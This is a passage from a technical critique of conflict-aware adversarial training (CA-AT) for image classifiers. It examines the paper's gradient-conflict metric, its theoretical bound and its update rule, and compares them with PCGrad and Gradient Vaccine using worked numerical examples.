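$$\mu = \|g_c\|\,\|g_a\|\,\big(1-\cos(g_c,g_a)\big) = \|g_c\|\,\|g_a\| - g_c\cdot g_a$$

The metric $\mu$ was meant to be small when both losses had converged and the two gradients agreed on the next step. Combining these aims in one number makes $\mu$ hard to interpret, as a few examples with small vectors show.

| $g_c$ | $g_a$ | Inner product | Cosine | Opposed signs | $\mu$ |
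|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (4, 3) | 24 | 0.96 | 0 of 2 | 1 |
| (3, 4) | (40, 30) | 240 | 0.96 | 0 of 2 | 10 |
| (3, 4) | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 1 of 2 | 25 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | (−0.3, −0.4) | −0.25 | −1 | 2 of 2 | 0.5 |
| (6, 2, 3) | (6, −2, −3) | 23 | 0.47 | 2 of 3 | 26 |

The gradients in the first row almost coincide, but $\mu$ is still positive because it is zero only if the directions match exactly or one of the gradients is zero. Making the adversarial gradient ten times longer makes $\mu$ ten times larger without changing the angle. The fourth row has the only pair in the table that conflicts in the usual sense, but its $\mu$ is the lowest because its gradients are short. The last row has the highest $\mu$, and its gradients have opposite signs on most of the weights, but a step along either gradient would lower both losses.

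The inner product is negative exactly when $\mu$ exceeds $\|g_c\|\|g_a\|$, so identifying a conflict from $\mu$ also requires knowing the lengths of the gradients. For the toy classifier with weights (2, −1), $\mu$ is 0.011 even though a step along either gradient helped both objectives.

### A bound that grows with the budget

The main theoretical result of Xue and colleagues, their Theorem 1, is an upper limit on $\mu$ that grows with the square of the perturbation budget. It starts from the fact that $g_c$ and $g_a$ are the same function evaluated at two nearby images. For a small perturbation $\delta$, a first-order expansion gives

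$$g_a \approx g_c + H\delta, \qquad H = \frac{\partial g_c}{\partial x}$$

The matrix $H$ has one row for each weight and one column for each pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which one component of the clean gradient changes with one pixel value.

The next step is exact. Expanding the squared length of $g_a - g_c$ and rearranging gives

$$\mu = \tfrac12\Big(\|g_a-g_c\|^2 - \big(\|g_a\|-\|g_c\|\big)^2\Big) \;\le\; \tfrac12\|g_a-g_c\|^2$$

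Substituting $H\delta$ for the difference then gives

$$\mu \;\lesssim\; \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H^\top H\,\delta \;\le\; \tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}\|\delta\|^2$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H^\top H$, the most that the matrix can stretch a squared length. Under an L2 budget, $\|\delta\|$ is at most $\varepsilon$ and the bound is $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\varepsilon^2$.

Under an L-infinity budget, each of the $d$ pixel values contributes at most $\varepsilon^2$ to $\|\delta\|^2$, so $\|\delta\|^2$ is at most $d\varepsilon^2$. Xue and colleagues wrote $d^2\varepsilon^2$ instead, and the 2025 conference version kept it. Their bound is valid but looser than necessary. For a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 pixel values, and a budget of 8/255, the correct bound is about 3.0, while theirs is about 9,300.

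The first-order expansion causes a more serious problem. For the toy classifier at its budget of 0.25, $H\delta$ is about (0.00, −0.13), while the true difference between the gradients is (0.04, −0.18). Half the squared length of $H\delta$ is 0.0088, which is less than the true $\mu$ of 0.0106, so the middle term of the chain is not an upper bound on $\mu$. The final expression, 0.0114, is larger than $\mu$ here, but it is not guaranteed to be in a deep network, where the gradient can change much more sharply between two images.

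The expansion is unnecessary if the weight gradient changes by at most a constant $L_{\theta x}$ times the size of the change to the input, as Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) assumed in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*. The exact inequality then gives $\mu \le \tfrac12 L_{\theta x}^2\varepsilon^2$ for a perturbation of any size, with the dependence on $d$ absorbed into the constant. But the constant has to hold everywhere the attacker can reach, so it may be very large. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that networks with the common ReLU activation do not satisfy their smoothness assumptions.

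Even a correct bound would not establish that conflict grows with the budget, because an upper bound can rise while the quantity it limits stays the same or falls. The bound also applies at fixed weights, but networks trained with different budgets have different weights, each with its own $H$. If training with a larger budget makes the gradient less sensitive to the image, $\lambda_{\max}$ falls and may offset the growth in $\varepsilon^2$.

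The budget also affects the lengths of the gradients. When Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, the gradient at the end of training was almost zero without perturbations and longer with larger budgets. Early in training, larger budgets gave shorter gradients. The budget can therefore raise or lower $\mu$ even if the angle between $g_c$ and $g_a$ stays the same.

The same algebra does say something useful about conflict in the usual sense. If the inner product is negative, then

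$$\|g_a - g_c\|^2 > \|g_c\|^2 + \|g_a\|^2$$

so the perturbation must change the gradient by more than the gradient's own length. That is difficult early in training, when the clean gradient is long. It becomes easier once the network fits the clean images well and $g_c$ has shrunk, so conflict should be more common late in training.

A single measurement of the conflict may also hold only briefly during training. Liu and colleagues showed that a small change in the weights can abruptly change the worst perturbation, and with it the adversarial gradient. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the perturbations stayed similar when the weights moved in a random direction but changed dramatically when the weights moved along the direction of greatest curvature.

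### Logistic regression

In a linear model, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly, so the gradients need no approximation. Take a score $z = w^\top x + b$ and labels $y = \pm1$. The clean loss is $\ln(1+e^{-yz})$. Under an L-infinity budget, the worst perturbation and its effect on $yz$ are

$$\delta_i = -y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i), \qquad y\,w^\top\delta = -\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i| = -\varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

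The adversarial loss is therefore

$$L_a = \ln\!\big(1+e^{-yz+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\big)$$

The toy classifier has $\|w\|_1 = 3$, so a budget of 0.25 lowers its score by 0.75, which matches the drop that PGD found.

Let $p_c$ be the probability that the model assigns to the wrong class on the clean image, and $p_a$ the same probability on the perturbed one. Differentiating the two losses with respect to $w$ gives

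$$g_c = -p_c\,y\,x, \qquad g_a = -p_a\,y\,(x+\delta) = p_a\big(-y\,x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)\big)$$

The adversarial gradient is scaled by $p_a$, which is larger than the clean gradient's $p_c$ because the attack lowers the probability the model assigns to the correct class. It also has an extra term, $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which pushes every weight towards zero at the same rate. Clean training has no such term, so the two losses conflict on weights that are useful on clean images but that an attacker can exploit.

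For one image, the measure of Xue and colleagues becomes

$$\mu = p_c\,p_a\big(\|x\|\,\|x+\delta\| - x\cdot(x+\delta)\big) \approx \tfrac12\,p_c\,p_a\,\|\delta_\perp\|^2$$

where $\delta_\perp$ is the part of the perturbation at right angles to the image, and the approximation holds for small budgets. Every $\delta_i$ has size $\varepsilon$, so $\|\delta_\perp\|^2$ is at most $d\varepsilon^2$. At fixed weights, $\mu$ should grow roughly as the square of the budget, and somewhat faster if $p_a$ rises much.

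Xue and colleagues tested this on MNIST, using only the digits 1 and 2 at a resolution of 32 × 32. They trained a logistic regression for 20 epochs with equal weight on the two losses, once for each of six budgets from 0.05 to 0.3. The measured $\mu$ grew almost quadratically with the budget. Both clean and adversarial accuracy fell as $\mu$ grew, and the researchers concluded that a larger gradient conflict can harm both.

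That conclusion is too strong, because a larger budget also makes the adversarial task harder and strengthens the penalty on the weights, and either could lower accuracy whatever the angle between the gradients. They also plotted the gradients of individual images with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional points on a plane, and found that the clean and adversarial gradients formed increasingly separate groups. But t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods, not angles, so the groups can look separate even when their gradients point in nearly the same direction.

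In this experiment, the two gradients for a single image almost certainly do not conflict in the usual sense of having a negative inner product. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the inner product is $p_c\,p_a$ times the sum of $x_i(x_i+\delta_i)$ over all pixels. A black pixel adds nothing to that sum, and a white pixel adds at least $1-\varepsilon$. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so the sum is positive even at a perturbation budget of $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

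Averages over many images can still conflict, because ones and twos pull the model's weights in opposite directions. If the two losses are weighted equally, training stops when $g_c + g_a = 0$, where the two average gradients are either both zero or exact opposites with a cosine of −1. Successful weighted-average training should therefore produce exactly opposite gradients whenever no single set of model weights can minimise both losses.

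In logistic regression, the clean and adversarial training losses are both convex in the weights, so every best trade-off between them minimizes their weighted average for some $\lambda$. Xue and colleagues measured the growth of $\mu$ most cleanly in this setting, where no other way of combining the gradients could beat a well-chosen fixed $\lambda$ on those losses. A large $\mu$ is therefore not evidence that the weighted average has failed, though a better rule might lead deep networks, whose losses are not convex, to a better solution.

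### The measurements on CIFAR

Xue and colleagues also tracked $\mu$ while training ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They compared weighted-average training at $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$ with CA-AT, which turns the adversarial gradient towards the clean one until the cosine between the two reaches a target $\gamma$, here 0.8 or 0.9. CA-AT had the lower $\mu$ in each comparison. The result also held when they replaced PGD in training with three versions of APGD, the automatic-step-size attack used in AutoAttack.

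In one of the runs, the curve for $\gamma = 0.9$ fluctuated between epochs 60 and 90. Xue and colleagues attribute this to their learning rate schedule, which sets a high rate around that time. This explanation is plausible, and it is another example of $\mu$ responding to something other than the conflict between the two goals.

Nearly every pair of gradients has a positive $\mu$, so a positive value on CIFAR is not by itself evidence of conflict. The lower $\mu$ under CA-AT is more informative, but it has two possible explanations. CA-AT may lead the network to weights where the gradients point in more similar directions. Or, because CA-AT gives the clean gradient more influence, the network may fit the clean images better, which shortens $g_c$ and lowers $\mu$ without changing the angle. A network trained only on clean images could also have a low $\mu$, because its clean gradient nearly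 vanishes, while having no robustness at all. Plots of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them would distinguish these explanations. Xue and colleagues plotted these for the MNIST regression, but only $\mu$ for CIFAR.

### Earlier measurements in object detection

*Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (Dong, Wei and Lin, 2022) reported gradient conflict between the clean and adversarial losses during adversarial training for object detection, where a network must both locate and classify objects. Two years later, Xue and colleagues described their work as the first to observe such a conflict during adversarial training. Making a network robust lowers clean accuracy much more in detection than in classification. On clean images from PASCAL VOC, a standard detector scored 77.5% in mean average precision, the usual accuracy measure for detection, while an adversarially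 trained detector called MTD scored 48.0%.

To see whether clean and adversarial images interfere, Dong and colleagues recorded the trained MTD detector's loss on batch B, trained the detector for five steps on batch A, and recorded the loss on B again. They repeated the test 3,000 times, drawing two random batches each time.

When both batches were clean, training on one lowered the loss on the other for most images. Training on clean images raised the loss on most adversarial images, and training on adversarial images also raised the loss on clean ones. Adversarial training hurt the clean loss more than clean training hurt the adversarial loss.

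This test improves on comparing angles because it measures the actual effect of an update, including the curvature that an inner product ignores, on images that the update did not use. The comparison between clean batches is a useful control because the loss would probably have risen there as well if the steps had been too large. The test may understate the harm to robustness, since the attack on the test images used the detector as it was before the five steps, and a fresh attack would usually find worse perturbations.

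Dong and colleagues also compared the gradients directly, using what they call gradient entanglement:

$$R = \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}$$

This measure is the length of one gradient along the direction of the other, divided by the other's length. In the MTD detector, it was high in most layers and negative in the first few. The researchers interpret both findings as interference. They argue that a robust detector should already have learned the features that clean and adversarial images share, so the gradients for the remaining features should be nearly perpendicular. Under the usual definition, though, a high positive value means the gradients agree, so only the first few layers were in conflict.

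The two results are hard to reconcile, because if the gradients mostly agree, a small step on one kind of image should also lower the loss on the other. Five steps with momentum on a single batch may move the weights too far for a first-order estimate to hold, or the gradients may agree on the images used to compute them but not on new ones. The loss-change test is the better evidence, since the purpose of training is to lower the loss on other images.

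CA-AT's claim to be first is therefore too broad. Xue and colleagues do appear to have been the first to connect a measure of conflict to the perturbation budget, and they studied image classification, not detection. It is uncertain how far the detection results apply to classifiers, because classifiers lose much less clean accuracy than detectors do.

### How often the gradients oppose each other

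Direct measurements of the cosine between $g_c$ and $g_a$ in CIFAR classifiers are scarce, but one set of results allows a rough estimate. Ye and colleagues trained a WRN-28-4 on CIFAR-10 with updates that combine the clean gradient, the adversarial gradient, and a second adversarial gradient computed after a small harmful change to the weights. They recorded the component of each update along the clean gradient, using the same formula as gradient entanglement. In one setting, this component averaged 0.27 over the last 50 epochs, even though the update subtracted part of the clean gradient.

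The average coefficients at the best checkpoints in that setting were −0.326 for the clean gradient, 0.601 for the adversarial gradient and 0.725 for the second adversarial gradient. The clean gradient contributes its own coefficient to the component, so the other two must have contributed about 0.60 together. Dividing that by the sum of their coefficients gives an average contribution of 0.45 per unit of coefficient. A step along a typical adversarial gradient in these networks therefore makes nearly half as much progress on the clean loss as an equally scaled step along the clean gradient.

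The 0.45 figure is rough, because the coefficients and the components come from different averages, and an average can hide many batches with negative values. The cosine is probably lower than 0.45, since the adversarial gradients seem likely to be longer than the clean one. Still, the estimate suggests that the gradients broadly agree, even late in training.

Other kinds of training provide a baseline for the sign measure. *Beyond Losses Reweighting* (2022) reports conflicting gradients in about half of all batches when one network learned two image-recognition tasks with ordinary training. In *Addressing Gradient Misalignment in Data-Augmented Training for Robust Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025), the gradients for original and augmented recordings conflicted in about 25% of training steps. A moderate rate of conflict is therefore normal when a network learns from two kinds of input, and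 would not by itself explain a loss of clean accuracy.

In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) found a cosine near zero and conflict on over 40% of the weights. This is the closest measurement of the share of opposed weights, but it compares the gradients of a classification loss and a loss that makes the network represent clean and perturbed images alike, rather than $g_c$ and $g_a$.

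Noise makes all of these figures harder to interpret. A batch of 128 images gives only an estimate of the gradient over the full training set, and the error matters most late in training, when the true gradient is short. Liu and colleagues found that at the end of ordinary training, random variation between batches accounted for most of the gradient's length. In a network with 10 million weights, the cosine between two random directions is typically within about 0.0003 of zero and is negative half the time. A conflict rate of 50% could therefore come from gradients that are unrelated, or from noise that hides a real relationship.

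The effect of noise depends on whether the two gradients come from the same images. With separate batches, the noise in one gradient is independent of the noise in the other, which pulls the measured cosine towards zero. If the noise in each gradient has nine times the squared length of the true gradient, a true cosine of 0.8 appears as 0.08. Larger batches would correct this underestimate.

Adversarial training normally computes the clean and adversarial gradients from the same batch, so their sampling errors are correlated. An image that pulls the clean gradient in an unusual direction is likely to pull the adversarial gradient in a similar one, which raises the cosine between them. The batch gradients can even have a positive cosine when the full-dataset gradients are exact opposites, as they are at the end of weighted-average training with $\lambda = 0.5$. CA-AT computes the cosine from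 one batch at a time, so it responds to both this shared noise and the real conflict between the gradients.

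## How CA-AT changes the training update

For each batch, CA-AT computes the clean gradient $g_c$ and the adversarial gradient $g_a$ separately. If the cosine between them is below a target $\gamma$, it adds just enough of $g_c$ to $g_a$ to raise the cosine to $\gamma$. The formula comes from multi-task learning, where two earlier rules, PCGrad and Gradient Vaccine, already included most of the method.

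### PCGrad and Gradient Vaccine

PCGrad, short for projecting conflicting gradients, is the method that *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* introduced. It leaves two gradients alone if their cosine is zero or positive. If the cosine is negative, it removes from each gradient the component that points against the other, and then adds the results. For the adversarial gradient, the projection is

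$$g_a' = g_a - \frac{g_a\cdot g_c}{\|g_c\|^2}\,g_c$$

Suppose $g_c = (1, 0)$ and $g_a = (-1, 2)$. Their plain sum is $(0, 2)$, which is perpendicular to $g_c$, so a small step along it leaves the clean loss unchanged. PCGrad turns $g_a$ into $(0, 2)$ and $g_c$ into $(0.8, 0.4)$, which add up to $(0.8, 2.4)$. This vector is about a quarter longer than the plain sum. A step along it lowers the clean loss and, to a first approximation, lowers the adversarial loss by as much as a step along the plain sum does.

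The new vector equals $1.2\,g_a + 2\,g_c$. With two losses, PCGrad always produces a weighted sum of the original gradients, with weights that change from step to step. Some weighted average of the two gradients therefore always points in the same direction as the PCGrad update.

A negative cosine does not by itself call for a correction. *Gradient Surgery* argues that the average gradient is still the right direction for lowering the total loss, and that conflict does harm only when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss curves sharply. A step then helps the dominant task less than the gradients predict and hurts the other task more. The paper proves that a PCGrad step beats an ordinary one under several conditions, one of which is

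$$\cos(g_1,g_2) \le -\frac{2\|g_1\|\|g_2\|}{\|g_1\|^2+\|g_2\|^2}$$

If one gradient is twice as long as the other, the cosine must be −0.8 or lower. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, yet they do not support altering gradients that already agree. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) adds that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and its convergence guarantee covers only two tasks. Adversarial training has only two losses, but the guarantee also requires them to be convex, and the losses of deep networks are not convex.

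Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2020) found in *Gradient Vaccine* that PCGrad rarely changed the gradients when one network learned to translate many languages, because the gradients for many pairs of languages already had positive cosine similarity. Related languages had more similar gradients. For example, the gradients for translating English into French were more similar to those for Spanish than to those for Hindi. A cosine similarity of 0.1 might therefore be normal for one pair and unusually low for another.

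GradVac gives each pair of tasks its own target cosine similarity between their gradients and raises any lower value to that target. The target is a running average of the cosines measured for that pair in each layer of the network, so GradVac acts when two gradients agree less than usual. With a target of zero, its formula reduces to PCGrad's projection.

CA-AT uses a fixed target, but most of GradVac's gain came from a moving one, set by a running average. Wang and colleagues tested translation with four languages and measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations. For translation out of English, ordinary joint training averaged 22.48 and the better of two PCGrad versions averaged 22.87. GradVac averaged 22.99 with a fixed target of 0.5 and 23.89 with the running average. For translation into English, GradVac with the fixed target scored 25.85, slightly below PCGrad's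 25.93.

### The rule and the algorithm

Let $\varphi = \cos(g_a, g_c)$. The CA-AT update is

$$g_* = \begin{cases} g_a + k\,g_c & \text{if } \varphi \le \gamma\\ g_c & \text{if } \varphi > \gamma\end{cases} \qquad\quad k = \frac{\|g_a\|\big(\gamma\sqrt{1-\varphi^2}-\varphi\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\big)}{\|g_c\|\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}$$

The expression $g_a + k\,g_c$ is GradVac's formula. Replacing GradVac's altered gradient with $g_a$, its reference gradient with $g_c$ and its target with $\gamma$ gives the same coefficient $k$. Xue and colleagues credit gradient surgery as their inspiration, but they do not list GradVac in the references of either the 2024 preprint or the 2025 conference paper. The two methods differ in how they use the formula.

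| | GradVac | CA-AT |
|---|---|---|
| Target cosine | Running average for each pair of tasks | Fixed, for example 0.8 |
| Where it applies | Separately in each layer, in the best version | Once, across the whole network |
| Gradients it can alter | Those of any chosen tasks | Only the adversarial gradient |
| Update below the target | Sum of all gradients, after alteration | Altered adversarial gradient alone |
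| Update above the target | Plain sum of all gradients | Clean gradient alone |

When a batch has an unusual cosine between gradients, GradVac moves it back towards its usual value. CA-AT probably sets the cosine well above its usual value on most batches, at least late in training. This assumes that its networks resemble the WRN-28-4 networks of Ye and colleagues, for which a rough estimate put the cosine below 0.45.

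CA-AT processes each batch as follows:

1. It computes the average clean loss on the batch.
2. It attacks every image and computes the average loss on the perturbed versions. For the networks that Xue and colleagues trained from scratch, the attack was PGD with ten steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.
3. It differentiates the two losses separately, which gives two vectors with one entry per weight.
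4. It computes $\varphi$ from the two vectors and forms $g_*$.
5. It moves the weights by $-\eta\, g_*$.

The optimiser used momentum of 0.9, which mixes each update with a decaying sum of earlier ones. The target cosine therefore holds for the vector given to the optimiser, but the resulting change in the weights can have a different cosine with the current clean gradient.

CA-AT uses $g_c$ alone above the target because Xue and colleagues prioritize clean accuracy over robustness. They reason that when the conflict is mild, the update should protect clean accuracy. PCGrad treats both gradients alike.

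### Where the coefficient comes from

The adversarial gradient has a component along $g_c$, of length $\|g_a\|\varphi$, and a component perpendicular to it, of length $\|g_a\|\sqrt{1-\varphi^2}$. Adding $k\,g_c$ changes only the component along $g_c$. The two components form the short sides of a right triangle, with the update as the hypotenuse, and the cosine equals $\gamma$ when their ratio is $\gamma/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$. So $k$ must satisfy

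$$\|g_a\|\varphi + k\|g_c\| = \|g_a\|\sqrt{1-\varphi^2}\;\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}$$

Solving for $k$ gives the coefficient in the rule. Wang and colleagues reached the same result with the law of sines. The triangle also gives the length of the update:

$$\|g_*\| = \|g_a\|\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\varphi^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}$$

The length of the clean gradient does not appear in this formula. If $g_c$ becomes ten times shorter without changing direction, $k$ becomes ten times larger and the update stays the same. In weighted-average training, by contrast, the clean gradient loses influence as the network fits the clean images. Preserving the influence of a short clean gradient could help CA-AT maintain clean accuracy, but late in training that gradient may consist mostly of noise from the choice of batch, and CA-AT would amplify that noise too.

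### A worked example and the longer step

Take an adversarial gradient of length 2, a clean gradient of length 1, a cosine of 0.2 and a target of 0.8. Then $\sqrt{1-\varphi^2}$ is 0.980 and $\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ is 0.6, so

$$k = \frac{2\,(0.8\times 0.980 - 0.2\times 0.6)}{1\times 0.6} \approx 2.21$$

In coordinates where the clean gradient $g_c = (1, 0)$, the adversarial gradient is (0.40, 1.96) and the CA-AT update is (2.61, 1.96). PCGrad would leave both gradients unchanged because the cosine between them is positive.

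The table compares this update with the alternatives. "Clean progress" and "adversarial progress" are the inner products of the update with $g_c$ and $g_a$, which approximate how much a step lowers each loss per unit of learning rate.

| Update | Length | Cosine with $g_c$ | Clean progress | Adversarial progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial gradient alone ($\lambda = 1$) | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 4.00 |
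| Weighted average, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 1.20 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 2.20 |
| Plain sum, same as PCGrad | 2.41 | 0.58 | 1.40 | 4.40 |
| CA-AT, $\gamma = 0.8$ | 3.27 | 0.80 | 2.61 | 4.89 |
| CA-AT, shortened to 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.80 |

CA-AT makes the most progress on both losses, but it also takes the longest step. Its update is 2.7 times as long as the weighted average at $\lambda = 0.5$, one of the baselines that Xue and colleagues used. When CA-AT's update is shortened to the same length, it makes more progress than the average on the clean loss and less on the adversarial loss. Its advantage on both losses therefore comes from the longer step, while its direction gives the clean loss more priority than the average does.

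Any CA-AT update below the target can also be written as an ordinary weighted average with a higher learning rate:

$$g_a + k\,g_c = (1+k)\big[\lambda\, g_a + (1-\lambda)\,g_c\big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{1+k}$$

In the example, CA-AT takes the same step as weighted-average training with $\lambda = 0.31$ and a learning rate 3.2 times as high. Both numbers will be different on the next batch, and this variation is the only thing a fixed $\lambda$ and learning rate can't reproduce.

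The extra length is a confound in the experiments because Xue and colleagues used the same learning rate and other settings for CA-AT and the baseline. They trained with stochastic gradient descent, which does not correct for the length of the gradient. Raising $\gamma$ increases the length further, as the factor $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ rises from 1.40 at 0.7 to 1.67 at 0.8 and 2.29 at 0.9. Changing the target therefore changes both the effective learning rate and the balance between the losses, and either could affect the accuracy figures. Rescaling $g_*$ to the length of the baseline update or tuning the learning rate for each method would separate the two effects. Wang and colleagues mention that GradVac could rescale each altered gradient to its old length, but they found this step unnecessary.

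### How the update changes with the cosine

The next table uses the same gradient lengths and target and varies only the cosine. The third column gives the equivalent $\lambda$, the adversarial gradient's share of the weight.

| $\varphi$ | $k$ | Equivalent $\lambda$ | Length | Clean progress | Adversarial progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.80 | 3.20 | 0.24 | 2.00 | 1.60 | −1.12 |
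| −0.60 | 3.33 | 0.23 | 2.67 | 2.13 | 0 |
| 0 | 2.67 | 0.27 | 3.33 | 2.67 | 4.00 |
| 0.50 | 1.31 | 0.43 | 2.89 | 2.31 | 5.31 |
| 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.04 | 1.64 | 4.09 |
| 0.81 | none | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.62 |

When the conflict is strong, CA-AT sacrifices robustness by taking a step that lowers the clean loss but raises the adversarial loss. This happens whenever the cosine $\varphi$ is below $-\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$, which is −0.6 for a target of 0.8 and −0.44 for a target of 0.9. At a cosine of −0.8, CA-AT therefore raises the adversarial loss, whereas PCGrad's clean progress is 0.36 and its adversarial progress is 1.44 for the same pair of gradients, so a small step lowers both losses. Favouring the clean loss fits CA-AT's stated priority, but most people would not call it resolving the conflict.

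The coefficient $k$ increases as the cosine falls to $-\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$, where it reaches its maximum of 3.33 in the example, and decreases as the cosine falls further. Xue and colleagues write that $k$ increases as the cosine falls, which puts more emphasis on the clean loss when the conflict is worse, but this is true only above that point.

The CA-AT update jumps when $\varphi$ crosses the target of 0.8. As $\varphi$ rises towards 0.8, CA-AT adds less and less clean gradient, so the update becomes almost purely adversarial. Above 0.8, the update uses only the clean gradient. A batch with a cosine of 0.79 therefore trains the network almost entirely on perturbed images, while a batch with a cosine of 0.81 trains it only on clean ones, even though the gradients conflict almost equally in both. GradVac has no such jump because it adds the gradients together. Its correction shrinks to zero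 as $\varphi$ approaches the target and stays at zero above it, so the update is close to $g_a + g_c$ on both sides.

The switch can slow progress on the clean loss, which it is meant to protect. In the table, clean progress falls from 1.64 to 1.00 as the cosine crosses the target, because the clean gradient is shorter than the adversarial gradient. At the crossing point, $g_c$ alone makes less clean progress than $g_a$ whenever $g_a$ is more than $1/\gamma$ times as long as $g_c$, or 1.25 times for a target of 0.8. This is likely late in training, when the network already fits most clean images.

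How much the jump matters depends on how often the cosine exceeds the target. Values above 0.8 are most likely early in training, when perturbations have not yet had much effect on the gradient. If many batches in a row exceeded the target, CA-AT would amount to ordinary training without attacks. That would probably correct itself, because ordinary training makes a network easier to attack, which should make the two gradients diverge and bring the adversarial one back into the update. CA-AT would then switch between ordinary and adversarial training as the gradients agree or diverge, though this is a guess about the dynamics.

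Noise makes the switch less predictable, since a batch whose cosine is near the target can fall on either side by chance. A target that suits one batch size also may not suit another. Wang and colleagues found lower cosines in their translation models with batches of 125,000 tokens (pieces of words) than with batches of 500,000, though the effect may differ for CA-AT, which computes both gradients from the same images. A running average like GradVac's would adjust to the batch size automatically.

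### When the gradients are exactly opposed

Xue and colleagues motivate CA-AT with the extreme case $g_a = -g_c$. An equally weighted average is then zero, so training stops. They write that the CA-AT update would stay close to the clean gradient and keep the network from getting stuck at a suboptimal point.

Their formula gives a different answer. With $\varphi = -1$, the term $\sqrt{1-\varphi^2}$ vanishes and the coefficient becomes

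$$k = \frac{\|g_a\|\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}{\|g_c\|\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} = \frac{\|g_a\|}{\|g_c\|} = 1$$

so $g_* = g_a + g_c = 0$, and CA-AT stops as well. The geometry leaves no alternative: both gradients lie on one line, and no vector on that line has a cosine of 0.8 with $g_c$. PCGrad also gives zero in this case, as *Gradient Surgery* acknowledges.

CA-AT stops in more situations than the weighted average does. If $g_a = -2g_c$, the average at $\lambda = 0.5$ is $-0.5\,g_c$, which still lowers the adversarial loss. The CA-AT update, however, is zero whenever the two gradients are exactly opposed, whatever their lengths. With exact gradients, CA-AT could therefore stop at any such point. The target does not determine which one, whereas a fixed $\lambda$ specifies the ratio of the two gradients at the stopping point.

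Real batches are noisy, so exactly opposed gradients are very unlikely, and the argument may work better for gradients that are nearly opposed. If two gradients have length 1 and a cosine of −0.99, their equally weighted average has a length of 0.07 and the CA-AT update has a length of 0.24, so CA-AT does move faster. But per unit of learning rate, its step lowers the clean loss by 0.19 and raises the adversarial loss by 0.17, so most of the improvement on one objective is offset by the loss on the other.

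In the motivating case, where $g_a = -g_c$, any small step that lowers one loss raises the other by the same amount, so no update rule can do better than trade one loss for the other at that point. A deep network may have a better solution elsewhere, but the two gradients don't show where it is.

### The coefficient's label and the limit at γ = 1

Both versions of the CA-AT paper describe the rule as minimising $L_c + \lambda^* L_a$, a "convex combination" of the two losses, where $\lambda^*$ is the coefficient $k$. The formula and the pseudocode multiply $k$ by the clean gradient, so the loss should be $L_a + \lambda^* L_c$. This seems to be a notation slip, because the explanation that follows correctly associates a larger $\lambda^*$ with more emphasis on the clean loss. Implementing the printed loss would instead emphasise robustness when the conflict is worse. A convex combination also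 requires weights that add up to 1, but the weights here are 1 and $\lambda^*$, which is one source of the longer step.

The coefficient in the corrected expression depends on the network's weights through both gradients, but CA-AT treats it as a constant and recomputes it for every batch. CA-AT therefore does not minimise even the corrected expression, and over many steps its updates do not reduce any single objective. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent* makes the same criticism of PCGrad.

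The CA-AT update rule is undefined when the target $\gamma$ is 1, although Xue and colleagues plotted results for that setting and the conference paper equates it with ordinary training on clean images. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the branch that uses $g_c$ alone never applies, and the coefficient in the other branch has $\sqrt{1-\gamma^2} = 0$ in its denominator. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the direction of the update approaches that of $g_c$, but its length grows without limit. The factor $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ is 7.1 at 0.99 and 22.4 at 0.999. An implementation needs a special case that substitutes the clean gradient at exactly 1, and the written rule has none. The results for $\gamma = 1$ are therefore best read as a separate run of ordinary training, and they don't show how CA-AT behaves with targets just below 1.

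### The cost of two gradients

Weighted-average training adds the two losses and differentiates the total, which gives only the combined gradient. CA-AT must compute $g_c$ and $g_a$ separately to measure the angle between them.

Differentiating the two losses separately adds little arithmetic, since it takes about as many operations as differentiating their sum. Both methods process every clean image and every perturbed image once after the attack, and the ten attack steps account for most of the computation. Compared with PGD-AT, which skips the clean images, the additional forward and backward pass adds roughly a tenth to the computation. The inner product and the two lengths that CA-AT needs require few operations by comparison.

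Memory is the larger overhead, because the program must hold two full gradients at once. For ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, the second gradient takes about 45 megabytes, a small fraction of a modern graphics card's memory. For a model with a billion weights, it would take about 4 gigabytes. When several processors share a batch, they must also exchange both gradients before computing the cosine, which doubles the gradient data they send.

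Xue and colleagues state that CA-AT improves both accuracies without requiring more training time or computing resources. For small networks, this is nearly correct relative to weighted-average training. However, they write in the conference paper's conclusion that CA-AT is more suitable for parameter-efficient fine-tuning than for full fine-tuning of large models such as vision transformers, because of the computing resources the gradient operation needs. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning freezes most of a pretrained network and trains only small added modules, so the two gradients have far fewer entries.

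## CA-AT's reported results and what stronger attacks show

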